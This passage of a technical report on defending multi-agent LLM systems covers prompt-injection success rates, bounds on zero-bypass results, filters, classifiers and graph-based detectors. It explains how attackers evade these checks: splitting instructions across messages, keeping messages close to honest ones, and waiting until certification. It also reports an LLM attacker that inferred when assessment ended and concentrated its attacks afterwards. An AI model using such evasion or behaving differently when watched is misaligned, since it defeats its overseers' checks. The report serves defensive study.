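| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
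| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Every measured rate is lower than the rate the formula gives, and for the older models the gap is widest after many attempts. Such a gap would be expected if some scenarios are much harder than others. CAISI found such differences in its tests, where attacks succeeded far more often on some of the five tasks than on others. The formula is therefore a poor way to predict the result of a long attack from that of a short one.

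The same caution applies to the low rates for Claude Opus 5. It did best among the models compared in July 2026, although Mythos 5, also from Anthropic, was close behind with 2.6% within 15 attempts. Models from other developers did much worse. Schneier reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Opus 5. But a compromised agent may be able to send 200 messages. If the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts, a 2.0% rate after 15 attempts is consistent with anything from 2% to about 24% after 200, depending on how much the scenarios differ, and only a test with 200 attempts can narrow that range.

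The environment can matter more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. On the graphical interface, attackers succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

Some developers allow many attempts but report the success rate per attempt. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reports that 1.4% of the attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with its newest safeguards. If the attacker used all its attempts, that is an average of 1.4 successes per environment. The percentage would be the same whether the successes occurred in a few environments or in nearly all of them.

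OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are also averages over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives 3.77% for Sol against instructions hidden in content, and adds that this is not the probability of a breach in a live system. The two measures can differ widely. In the competition that Zou describes, participants produced 60,000 policy violations in more than 2 million chats, or about 3%, yet they broke all 50 agents.

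The number of attempts to assume depends on the attacker's position and on what happens after a failed attempt. The formula assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. If a guardrail blocks the sender after the first message it flags, a compromised agent may get only one or two tries. If the guardrail only drops the message, the agent can keep trying, so the success rate after many attempts matters more.

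### What zero bypasses show

A test with no bypasses does not show that the true bypass rate is zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, n runs all pass without a bypass with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For all but very small n, this upper limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Zero bypasses in 133 runs give an upper limit of 2.3%. Any guardrail with a true bypass rate above 2.3% would have produced at least one bypass in more than 95% of such tests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a bypass.

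The rule works for any event that never occurred in a test. Dingeto and Leeney apply it to two filters that detected none of 133 attacks, which means that the filters probably detect no more than 2.3% of such attacks.

A more general method, the Wilson interval, also works when the count is not zero. If x of n runs were bypasses and p̂ = x/n, the 95% interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

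When x is zero, the lower end of the interval is 0 and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For zero bypasses in 20 runs, the upper end is 16%, compared with 15% from the rule of three. The Wilson limit is slightly higher partly because its 5% error is split between both ends of the interval, while the rule of three puts all of it at the upper end. Under both methods, zero bypasses in 20 runs is consistent with a guardrail that misses one attack in seven.

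In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the attack success rate is again 2.3%. This is strong by past standards, but a company whose agents visit thousands of hostile pages could still see some attacks succeed.

The limit covers only sampling error. It holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test, which an adaptive attacker will try to prevent. Zero successes for a static attack in 80 scenarios would give GPT-5 Mini an upper limit of less than 4%, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75%. Running the same static attack on thousands more scenarios would have moved the limit even further from 75%. Similarly, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.05% for a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts, but Willison (2026)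 warns that those attempts offer no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

### Runs that share a task

All these intervals assume independent runs. Agent tests often violate this assumption because they repeat each task many times. If a guardrail misses an attack once, it will probably miss the same attack on the same task again, so the second run adds little information.

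Han's 900 runs had an attack success rate of 27.0%, with a Wilson interval of 24.2% to 30.0%. This interval assumes the runs are independent, but they consist of only 45 combinations of agent program, model and attack version, each repeated 20 times. In at least two of these combinations, all 20 runs ended the same way.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 when runs in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always agree. With groups of m runs each, n runs are worth about as much as

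n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.5 in Han's data, the 900 runs would be worth about 86, and the interval would widen to roughly 19% to 37%. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 45.

The right interval depends on what is being estimated. For the average across exactly these 45 combinations, the repeats are useful and the narrow interval is, if anything, too wide. Readers usually want to know the rate for other models and agent programs, and the precision of that estimate depends mostly on the number of combinations. Even the wide interval is too narrow for that purpose, because many of the combinations share a model and all of them use one of only three agent programs.

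The problem also affects tests that count messages instead of tasks. Dingeto and Leeney calculate one of their detection rates from 269 tool responses, which come from only 96 scenarios. Their bootstrap resamples individual responses as if they were independent, which probably makes the interval too narrow. Resampling whole scenarios, with all their responses, would avoid this. In an adaptive test, the 800 attempts in one scenario are even more closely linked, because the attacker builds each one on the last. These attempts show how the scenario responds to pressure, but should be counted as a single scenario when calculating the interval.

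### Certificates and attackers who wait

A company may test an outside agent before connecting its own agents to it, and approve the outside agent if it passes. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) examines what such an approval can guarantee. The tester chooses a reference rate p₀ of violations that it regards as normal, a higher rate q that it wants to rule out, and a small error probability β. It then runs the test one episode at a time until the evidence is strong enough to issue a certificate.

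If the probability of a violation is at least q in every episode of the assessment, regardless of what happened in earlier episodes, the system receives a certificate with probability at most β. The episodes don't need to be independent. This guarantee applies only to the assessment, and it doesn't give the probability that the system is safe or rule out that an attacker has access to the system.

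The standard rule updates the evidence by comparing how likely each result is under the two rates, p₀ and q. An episode without a violation multiplies the evidence by (1 − p₀)/(1 − q), and a violation divides it by q/p₀. The tester issues the certificate when the evidence reaches 1/β.

The choice of rates largely determines how demanding the test is. For one set of AgentDojo tests, Singh derived a reference rate of 16.8% from 20 unattacked runs without a violation, using a slightly more cautious method than the Wilson interval. With an excluded rate of 88% and an error probability of 0.625%, which Singh also uses, the rule requires only three clean episodes in a row. A system with violations in 88% of episodes would pass only 0.17% of the time, so the certificate is valid, but it rules out only very high violation rates. Ruling out a rate slightly above the reference takes far more episodes.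 In one of the robot tasks that Singh examines, excluding a rate one percentage point above the reference of 45% would require about 23,000 episodes on average, but the budget was 40.

Running more episodes does not protect against an attacker who waits until the system is certified before attacking. During the assessment, the system has the same violation rate as a clean one, so the certificate is correct when issued. The test's guarantee covers only systems whose violation rate is at least q throughout the assessment, so it does not cover this system.

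Singh also calculates the expected number of violations when an attacker waits for the certificate and then attacks in every remaining episode. If there are n episodes in total, a clean system would be certified after episode S, and the attack causes a violation in a share v of the episodes in which it is active, the expected number is v × (n − S), averaged over the possible values of S. For example, if the certificate comes after episode 3 of 40 and the attack works half the time, the expected number is 18.5.

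Delaying the certificate does not reduce the harm from an attacker who waits for it if the certificate still authorises the same number of unsupervised episodes. If there are H such episodes, a clean system passes with probability c, and the violation rate is p in a clean system and v under attack, the attacker causes H × (v − p) × c extra violations on average. For 100 episodes, an attack that works half the time, a clean rate of zero and a 95% chance of passing, the average is 47.5. A stricter test can reduce this number only by failing clean systems more often.

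The argument applies to an attacker that can imitate a clean system perfectly, knows when the certificate has arrived, keeps its access, and faces no further checks. An authenticated agent from another organisation could meet all four conditions. It could report correct bank accounts during a trial period and wait for the company to stop checking.

Singh tested the strategy in simulations. In one, language models controlled cooperating robots. An attacker who became active after certification produced commands that brought the robots too close together in 34 of 36 episodes. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, this switch added 1.98 security violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). The banking agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older model.

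Another experiment did not assume that the attacker knows when the certificate has arrived. The attacker, a language model with a hostile goal, received only a signal that indicated the correct phase 80% of the time. On average, it put the probability that the assessment was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards, and it concentrated its attacks in the later phase. When the signal was random, the averages were 14% and 49%, so the model had partly inferred the phase from the procedure itself.

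The remedy is to keep checking after approval and withdraw the certificate when violations accumulate. Singh proves that one such monitor limits violations above the reference rate to roughly the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes would allow only about ten times as many excess violations. In a test against an attacker who could see the monitor's rule and current reading, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks. Part of that drop occurred because the system carried out fewer tasks after the monitor withdrew the certificate.

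## Filters that read each message

A filter reads a message before the receiving model does and decides from the text whether to let it through. In the invoice example, a filter between the researcher and the reviewer could pass the report on, block it or rewrite it. Neither agent has to change, so filters are easy to add to an existing system.

### From a score to a decision

Most filters turn the text into a score and compare the score with a threshold. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, describe a simple version for multi-agent systems, built around a list of 20 known attack phrases. A small language model converts each phrase, and each sentence of the incoming message, into a vector, which is a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are, with 1 for the same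 direction and values near 0 for unrelated texts. The message gets the highest similarity found between any of its sentences and any phrase on the list:

risk = max cos(sentence, phrase).

Because the filter uses the highest value and not the average, a long harmless text can't dilute one suspicious sentence. At a risk of 0.60 or more, the filter blocks the message. Between 0.42 and 0.60, it keeps only the first two sentences, and below 0.42 it passes the message unchanged. Shortening is a crude way to rewrite a message, since it can also delete facts that the next agent needs. (The section on permission checks covers a filter that removes forged approvals.)

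Hossain and colleagues varied the filter's threshold and tested it against attacks placed in the user's request. With the small model Qwen3-4B running the agents, 80% of these attacks succeeded without a filter, 60% at a threshold of 0.775, 30% at 0.70 and 3% at 0.60. At 0.15 the filter blocked all 30 attacks, but a threshold that low would probably also block a large share of legitimate messages.

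Another attacker knew the phrase list and gave the same instructions in other words. These attacks succeeded in 19 of 30 runs without the filter and 18 of 30 with it. With GPT-5 and Llama 3.1, the filter made no difference.

The filter was also placed at several points between agents, but the experiment provides less evidence about how well it works there. Even without a filter, attacks aimed at those internal messages succeeded in at most two of 30 runs, so there were few successful attacks to prevent.

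### Trained classifiers and model judges

A phrase list matches only text that resembles its entries. A trained classifier is trained on thousands of texts that people or programs have labelled as attacks or harmless. It is usually a small model that produces one number and can run on an ordinary processor in a fraction of a second. A judge is a general language model that is given a question about the message, such as whether it tries to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. Its score can be the probability that it answers "yes". A judge needs no special training and can take the user's request into account, but it requires an extra model call for every message. Its input also includes the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to manipulate the judge as well.

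Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 classifiers and two judges on three benchmarks, none of which included text from other agents. AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, supplied the text that tools return to an agent. BIPIA supplied emails, tables and code with inserted instructions.

The performance of the classifier PIGuard depends heavily on its threshold. At the default setting, it flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including a plain confirmation that a password had been changed. If the agent had to stop at every flag, 59.8% of legitimate tasks would have failed. This fits the sharp drop in completed tasks that Nasr and colleagues found with PIGuard. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged 1% of harmless outputs, it caught only 2.1% of the attacks.

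When attacks are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is only 1%. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches 80% of attacks. Out of 100,000 messages, it will flag 80 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so about 93% of its alarms are false.

The table shows the share of attacks that some of the filters caught at a 1% false positive rate. The remaining share is the bypass rate.

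| Filter | Type | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | Classifier | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | Classifier | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | Classifier | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | Classifier | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

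A filter's result on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its result on another. PIGuard is the best filter on BIPIA but close to useless on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA texts in PIGuard's training data, which explains its score there. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not. Training on texts of the same form therefore helped, but familiarity with the attack's wording did not. Horizon-Labs, the best classifier on both agent benchmarks, was trained on text typical of agents, and its training data doesn't overlap with any of the three benchmarks.

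The two judges did worse than the best classifiers on every benchmark, but both are small models from 2024, and a larger current model might do better. The attacks were also static, so Liu treats all the detection rates as upper bounds.

The judges had the advantage of seeing the user's request, which small classifiers seem unable to use. Sheltron, one of the classifiers in Liu's test, can accept the request as an extra input, though its documentation does not describe this use. Adding the request lowered its detection rate from 20.1% to 9.0% on AgentDojo and from 95.2% to 65.4% on τ-bench.

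Dingeto and Leeney trained a classifier on pairs of requests and tool responses, and at first it made no errors on the test data. But when they paired harmless responses with requests from the attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of those responses, because it had learned which requests belonged to attack scenarios. After they corrected the training data, the classifier ignored the request altogether.

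### A filter between A2A agents

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *AEP*, tested a filter on messages between agents with different owners, which is much closer to the case of the supervisor and an outside payment agent. Their network had 16 benign agents and two malicious ones, one that tried to obtain private information and one that tried to inject content into its peers' work. The agents communicated over A2A, and a small safety model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, screened every message when it was sent and again when it was received.

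The model labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, and the risk score was one minus the probability of "safe". The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in a public dataset while flagging at most 1% of its harmless texts. Injection success over A2A was 100% in coding, everyday services and research tasks, both with and without the filter.

In this study, an injection counts as successful once an agent accepts the content into its context, memory, plans or reply. The reported figure is therefore closer to what this report calls a bypass rate than to an attack success rate. It shows that the filter let everything through, but not how often the receiving agents then did what the attacker wanted.

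The 1% rate is also uncertain. The calibration used 200 harmless texts and allowed the filter to wrongly flag at most two. Two errors in 200 are consistent with a true rate between 0.3% and 3.6%. The texts were not messages between agents, and Liu found that a rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 1.2% of harmless emails and 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo.

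The study tested one filter, Qwen3Guard, with its standard instructions at one pair of thresholds. It probably failed because it looks for unsafe content, and an injected instruction can look safe. It may have been more useful against the other malicious agent. In the main experiment, which had no filter, agents on a network of the same size leaked 29% to 36% of protected items over A2A, and with the filter they leaked none.

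Agents using AEP, the protocol the researchers propose, exchange separate items, such as a stored fact, a tool's result or a skill, instead of free-form replies. The sender decides whether to share each item in full, clean it up first or withhold it. The receiver checks every incoming item and keeps the accepted ones apart from its working memory. A signed log records incidents, and agents with a poor record get fewer requests.

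With AEP, injection success was 0% in coding and everyday services and 2.9% in research. In a larger network of 64 benign agents, it was between 4.1% and 5.4%. Injection success rose to 100% when the researchers removed the safety checks, so the rest of the protocol gave no protection on this measure. The checks include a form of filtering, since they reject items that look like injections or misinformation. The comparison is therefore between a general-purpose filter and checks designed for this protocol, and it does not show that a protocol can do without filters.

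Wang, Zhai and colleagues used the same attacks against every system and describe no attacker who revised them after seeing AEP's checks. The attacks included paraphrased versions, but these were also fixed in advance, so the 0% results may not hold against an attacker who adapts. The paper also reports the rates without the number of attempts, so readers cannot use the rule of three to calculate upper limits for the zeros.

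In another experiment, malicious agents returned plausible but false claims, much like a researcher that reports an inflated invoice amount. Their replies contained no hidden instructions. When 40% of the agents were malicious, the A2A agents lost their entire task score without the filter and half of it with it. When 10% were malicious, they lost 2% of their score without the filter and 36% with it. This reversal may be due to chance, or the filter may have blocked useful replies.

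A filter has little evidence to use in such cases, because a false amount reads just like a correct one. AEP lost only 3.5% of its score in the harder condition, and its agents had stopped contacting malicious peers by the end. That protection comes from records of past behaviour, which the next section covers.

### A filter trained on its own benchmark

The AgentRedBench results suggest that training a filter on the right kind of text can make it work far better. Dingeto and Leeney, of the software company StackOne, compared four general filters with their own, AgentRedGuard. The attacks avoid open commands and exploit vague requests, for example by changing the recipient of an email that the user wanted to send. The test used 133 tool responses with attacks and 110 without.

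| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller version) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| WildGuard | 2 (1.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13 (9.8%) | 15 (13.6%) |
| AgentRedGuard | 132 (99.2%) | 0 (0%) |

ProtectAI flagged harmless responses more often than attacks, so its 9.8% doesn't show that it can tell them apart. The two zeros for Prompt Guard 2 are harder to interpret, because in Liu's comparison the same version caught 60.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo at a false positive rate of 1%. Those attacks are much more recognisable, but Liu also adjusted the threshold for each filter, while Dingeto and Leeney left it at 0.5. A filter that flags nothing at 0.5 might catch some attacks at a lower threshold.

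AgentRedGuard had a large advantage because it was trained on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless responses from the same benchmark. Two Claude models wrote both the training attacks and the attacks in the table, and every attack type in the test also appeared in training. The test included four business services that were absent from the attack training data, so the filter had not simply memorised those services. However, the harmless test responses resembled those in training.

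Further tests removed some of this overlap. When the developers left one attack type out of training, the filter caught between 81.7% and 88.6% of those attacks. It caught 85.5% of the attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those by Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which had written any training attacks. The filter still caught most attacks in these tests, but it missed 10% to 18% of them, up from under 1%. Each test changed either the attack type or the model writing the attacks, so a new model using a new type of attack might get through more often.

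Dingeto and Leeney also ran the filter in front of working agents, using attacks that had succeeded at least once without it. The attack success rate fell from 87.1% to 11.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with similar results for two other models. This test was again static, because the attacks did not change when the filter was on. The developers say the filter relies on surface patterns that recur across the attacks. An attacker who received the filter's verdicts could try to avoid those patterns, but the test did not include one.

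All of these attacks reached the agent through business software, and none came from a peer agent. A customer record rarely needs to contain instructions for an agent, so a filter can treat an instruction there as suspicious. But the supervisor's message to the executor is supposed to be an instruction. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) notes that agents cannot reliably tell injected instructions from legitimate messages between agents, and a filter that sees only the text has the same difficulty. No known test has measured how AgentRedGuard's false positive rate changes when it reads instructions between agents.

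### The built-in filter in Amazon Bedrock

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* reports a much better result for a general filter. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the multi-agent feature of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents. The team used Amazon's public demo of an energy management system, in which one supervisor directs three specialised agents. The attacker was an ordinary user of the system's chatbot.

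With the protections off, the attacker could address a chosen agent through the supervisor, learn about its instructions and tools, and make it use a tool with false data. In one case, an agent filed a fraudulent refund request. Unit 42 then confirmed that Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped all the demonstrated attacks.

The researchers developed these attacks while the filter was off, and they report no attempt to revise them once it was on. They also do not report the number of trials or the false positive rate. The test shows that the filter detected a handful of attacks that nobody had designed to evade it, but not how it would perform against an attacker who tries again after being blocked.

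The results do not contradict the AEP study, because the filters and the attackers differed. Bedrock's filter screens for attempts to manipulate a model, while Qwen3Guard screens for unsafe content. The Bedrock attacker also had to write to the system as a user, and a chatbot user who tries to direct the internal agents stands out more than a peer agent that sends them work. A company using Bedrock has good reason to turn the filter on, since the demonstrated attacks worked without it.

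### Instructions spread over several messages

A filter that reads each message separately can miss an instruction that an attacker has split across several messages. Each part may score below the filter's threshold even though the whole instruction would score far above it. The receiving model has all the parts in its context and can combine them. Better training cannot fix this weakness, because no single message contains the instruction.

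In the extreme case, each part looks exactly like a legitimate message. A filter that judges only the text must then treat the two alike, so it blocks each part no more often than it blocks legitimate messages. If its false positive rate is f and its errors are independent, all k parts get through with probability

(1 − f)^k.

If an attack is split into five messages that each look legitimate to the filter, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages, all five parts get through about 95% of the time. To stop half of such attacks, the filter would have to block about 13% of all legitimate messages. This is the worst case, since real attacks may leave more traces for the filter to detect.

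In *Agents Under Siege*, Shahroz, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that existing filters, including variants of Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, failed to stop attacks distributed across the messages between agents. A survey, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that filters become less effective when an attacker spreads instructions over several turns of a conversation.

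AgentRedBench includes chained scenarios, in which content from one business service leads the agent to change something in another. AgentRedGuard caught 88.2% of the injected responses in these scenarios. But the harmful content arrived in a single response each time, so the scenarios don't test whether the filter can detect an attack by combining content from several responses.

A filter could instead read everything in the receiver's context just before the receiver acts, which would bring the parts together if they had all arrived in recognisable form. Many small classifiers can't read that much at once. Those Liu tested accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), and a long report alone can exceed that. Splitting the context into sections would separate the parts again. A judge can read far more, but if the researcher in the invoice example sends one part to the reviewer and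 another to the supervisor, a filter in front of either agent receives only half of the instruction until the supervisor combines the parts in its own words.

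## Detectors and trust scores that compare agents

A filter checks one message at a time. Other guardrails compare an agent with its peers or with its own record, so they can use evidence that no single message contains. For example, if two researcher agents report different bank accounts for the same supplier, at least one must be wrong.

### How a graph detector works

A graph detector represents agents as points and the channels between them as lines. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one that runs after every round of messages. Like the phrase-list filter, it first uses a small language model to turn text into vectors. Each agent gets a vector for everything it has said so far, and each line gets one for the messages sent along it.

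A graph neural network then combines each agent's vector with those of its neighbours, the agents that write to it. The network learns the weights in training, but a simple version would take the midpoint between an agent's own vector and the mean of its neighbours' vectors. An agent at (1, 0) whose neighbours are all at (0, 1) would move to (0.5, 0.5), while an agent whose vector already matched its neighbours' mean would stay where it was. The combined vector reflects how the agent fits into the conversation. Repeating the step brings in information from more distant agents.

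Next, a classifier converts the combined vector into a probability that the agent is compromised. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained it on conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. If the probability is too high, the detector cuts the agent's outgoing links for the next round. The agent can still read what others write but can no longer influence them.

In one test, a chain of agents running on GPT-4o-mini answered multiple-choice questions. The attack success rate rose from 19.6% at the start to 34.5% by round 3 without the detector, and to 22.0% with it. The detector limited the spread but did not undo the initial damage. It acts after a round, when that round's messages have already arrived. Agents that debate for several rounds can still correct their answer, but the executor in the invoice example may already have paid.

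*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) replaces the trained classifier with a test of how predictable each agent is. Its model compresses the vectors and links from all rounds so far into a shorter description, then rebuilds the current round from it. Compression keeps common patterns and loses rare ones, so an agent whose rebuilt version differs greatly from the original gets a high anomaly score. The model learns from the conversation it monitors and needs no labelled attacks. After each round, GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest score.

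In one example, four agents worked on a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removed the malicious agent after the first round and an honest but mistaken one after the second, and the remaining two agreed on the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues report detection rates that average above 80%.

GUARDIAN's gain in accuracy was much smaller in some tests. With one of four GPT-4o agents compromised, the group answered 70.2% of questions correctly in an ordinary debate and 81.5% with GUARDIAN. But DyLAN, which organises the agents differently and has no dedicated defence, reached 80.1%. The test used 100 questions, so GUARDIAN's advantage over DyLAN was only one or two questions.

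All the agents in these tests had the same role, so unusual behavior was a reasonable sign of trouble and the group lost little when one agent was removed. In the invoice example, by contrast, the researcher's report should look different from the reviewer's approval, and removing the reviewer would remove the only check on the report. A detector for a system with different roles would have to learn what is normal for each one.

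### Training without attacks and checking before delivery

A classifier trained on known attacks may miss new ones. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore train on honest conversations only and create artificial attackers by shifting some of the vectors:

shifted vector = x + α‖x‖u.

Here x is the original vector, ‖x‖ is its length, u is a random direction of length 1, and α sets the size of the shift. With α = 0.5, the artificial attacker is half the original vector's length away from it. BlindGuard combines each agent's vector with the average of its neighbours and the average of the whole group. It then learns to place honest agents close together and the artificial attackers further away. An agent's suspicion score is the negative of its average similarity to all agents, including itself. BlindGuard cuts a suspicious agent's links in both directions.

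Suppose three of four agents have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the fourth. The three each score −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = −0.75, and the fourth scores −(1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = −0.40. The fourth has the highest score, so BlindGuard would cut it off first. The calculation is the same if the three are compromised and the fourth is the only honest agent. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) state the underlying assumption that most agents in a conversation are honest.

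A single vector for a whole message can hide a short malicious part, so XG-Guard adds a vector for every token. This also lets it show a human reviewer which words raised the score. However, it averages the token scores within each message, so ten malicious tokens in a 500-token report still carry only 2% of the weight. The phrase-list filter instead keeps the highest score it finds.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before it is delivered. It adds the message to a model of the agent network, then uses a graph neural network to estimate how the message would change the recipient, the other agents and the group as a whole. Each layer of the neural network represents one round of messages. If SAIGuard cannot accurately reconstruct the predicted state from patterns it learned in honest conversations, it treats the message as risky.

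The threshold comes from the errors that SAIGuard makes on honest conversations:

threshold = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD.

MAD is the median distance of those errors from their median, and k sets how strict the test is. With a median error of 1.0, a MAD of 0.2 and k = 3, the threshold is about 1.89. A few extreme values in the honest data barely change the threshold.

SAIGuard blocks risky messages that come from outside the system. If someone altered a message between two honest agents, it has the sender write the message again instead of cutting the sender off. This keeps a useful agent in the group, but it helps only if the sender is honest, because a compromised sender would get another chance to send a harmful message.

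Shi and colleagues justify focusing on the whole group with a six-agent experiment. An attack changed each agent's state by at most 3.00% but the combined state by 51.78%. If the combined state is a sum or an average, this gap is possible only when the agents' normal states largely cancel each other out. The result therefore supports looking at the group, but it doesn't show that the harm grew 17-fold.

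### A distance within which attacks pass

Detectors of this kind share a weakness that Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) describe in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. In their model, the detector gives a message with vector h a score s(h), which is higher when the message looks more honest, and accepts the message if s(h) is at least 0. Their theorem uses two quantities.

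The benign margin γ measures how safely honest messages pass. Every honest message scores at least γ. The Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the score can change. If two vectors are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most L × d.

Suppose an attack message lies a distance d from an honest one. The honest message scores at least γ, so the attack message scores at least γ − L × d. This is 0 or more whenever

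d ≤ γ / L.

The detector must therefore accept every message within γ/L of an honest one. With γ = 0.5 and L = 2, that distance is 0.25. An attack message 0.10 away from an honest message scores at least 0.3 and passes. One 0.25 away scores at least 0 and also passes. One 0.40 away could score as low as −0.3, so the detector may reject it, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

Rescaling the scores does not help, because doubling them doubles both γ and L. A designer can reduce the distance by making the score fall more steeply around honest messages or by moving the threshold closer to them. Both changes increase the risk of rejecting honest messages that differ slightly from those in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on obvious attacks increases the distance, because a classifier can then separate attacks from honest messages with a wide margin.

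The theorem is about vectors, so experiments are needed to find out whether any message within that distance would mislead other agents.

### Accuracy when attacks resemble honest messages

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks that keep the attacker's messages close to honest ones, and an obvious attack of the kind used in earlier studies. The table shows their results for agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. The distances are average cosine distances (one minus the cosine), and the last four columns show how often the group's majority answer was correct.

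| Property the attack changes | Attacker to honest agents | Between honest agents who disagree | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (obvious attack) | 0.236 | 0.198 | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Change between rounds (kept small) | 0.176 | 0.152 | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Malicious share of the message (kept small) | 0.156 | 0.162 | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
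| Disagreement among honest agents (increased) | 0.205 | 0.239 | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

Without a defence, the agents' accuracy was 65.0% when they were not attacked and averaged 38.8% under the three subtle attacks. Under the same attacks, accuracy averaged 39.3% with G-Safeguard, 32.6% with GUARDIAN and 52.7% with the confidence-based defence that Zhang and colleagues propose.

The distances help explain why the two graph detectors did so badly. When the malicious part of the message was small, the attacker's messages were 0.156 from honest ones on average, while honest agents that disagreed were 0.162 apart. A detector strict enough to catch the attacker at that distance would also cut off many honest dissenters. In the invoice example, the reviewer's job is to object when something looks wrong, so cutting it off for disagreeing would be a serious mistake.

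These cosine distances cannot be compared directly with the 0.25 in the worked example, because the theorem uses the straight-line distance to the nearest honest message. For vectors of length 1, a cosine distance of 0.156 corresponds to a straight-line distance of about 0.56.

G-Safeguard's average combines gains and losses in accuracy. G-Safeguard raised accuracy by 6.8 points when the attacker avoided sudden changes and by 4.0 points when honest agents disagreed more, but lowered it by 9.4 points when the malicious part was small. GUARDIAN lowered accuracy under all three subtle attacks.

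The average also excludes the obvious attack, which did the most damage to undefended agents. An attacker who could choose among the four attacks would reduce accuracy to 21.4% without a defence and to 30.2% with either graph detector. By this measure the detectors still helped, because the attacker would have to use a less damaging attack.

Results on other models and tasks were mixed too. Zhang and colleagues tested nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. Under the subtle attacks, G-Safeguard did better than no defence in six combinations, and GUARDIAN did so in two. G-Safeguard raised accuracy from 80.6% to 89.3% with Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, but lowered it from 38.3% to 23.3% with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reasoning tasks. The confidence-based defence improved accuracy in all nine combinations.

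### Confidence as a second signal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it chooses one. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is:

H = −Σ p log p.

If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.06. Zhang and colleagues average the highest entropies in a message and turn the result into a confidence score, which is low when the model was very uncertain at some points. One version of their defence blocks messages with low confidence. The other attaches the score to the message and tells the receiving model to give uncertain messages less weight.

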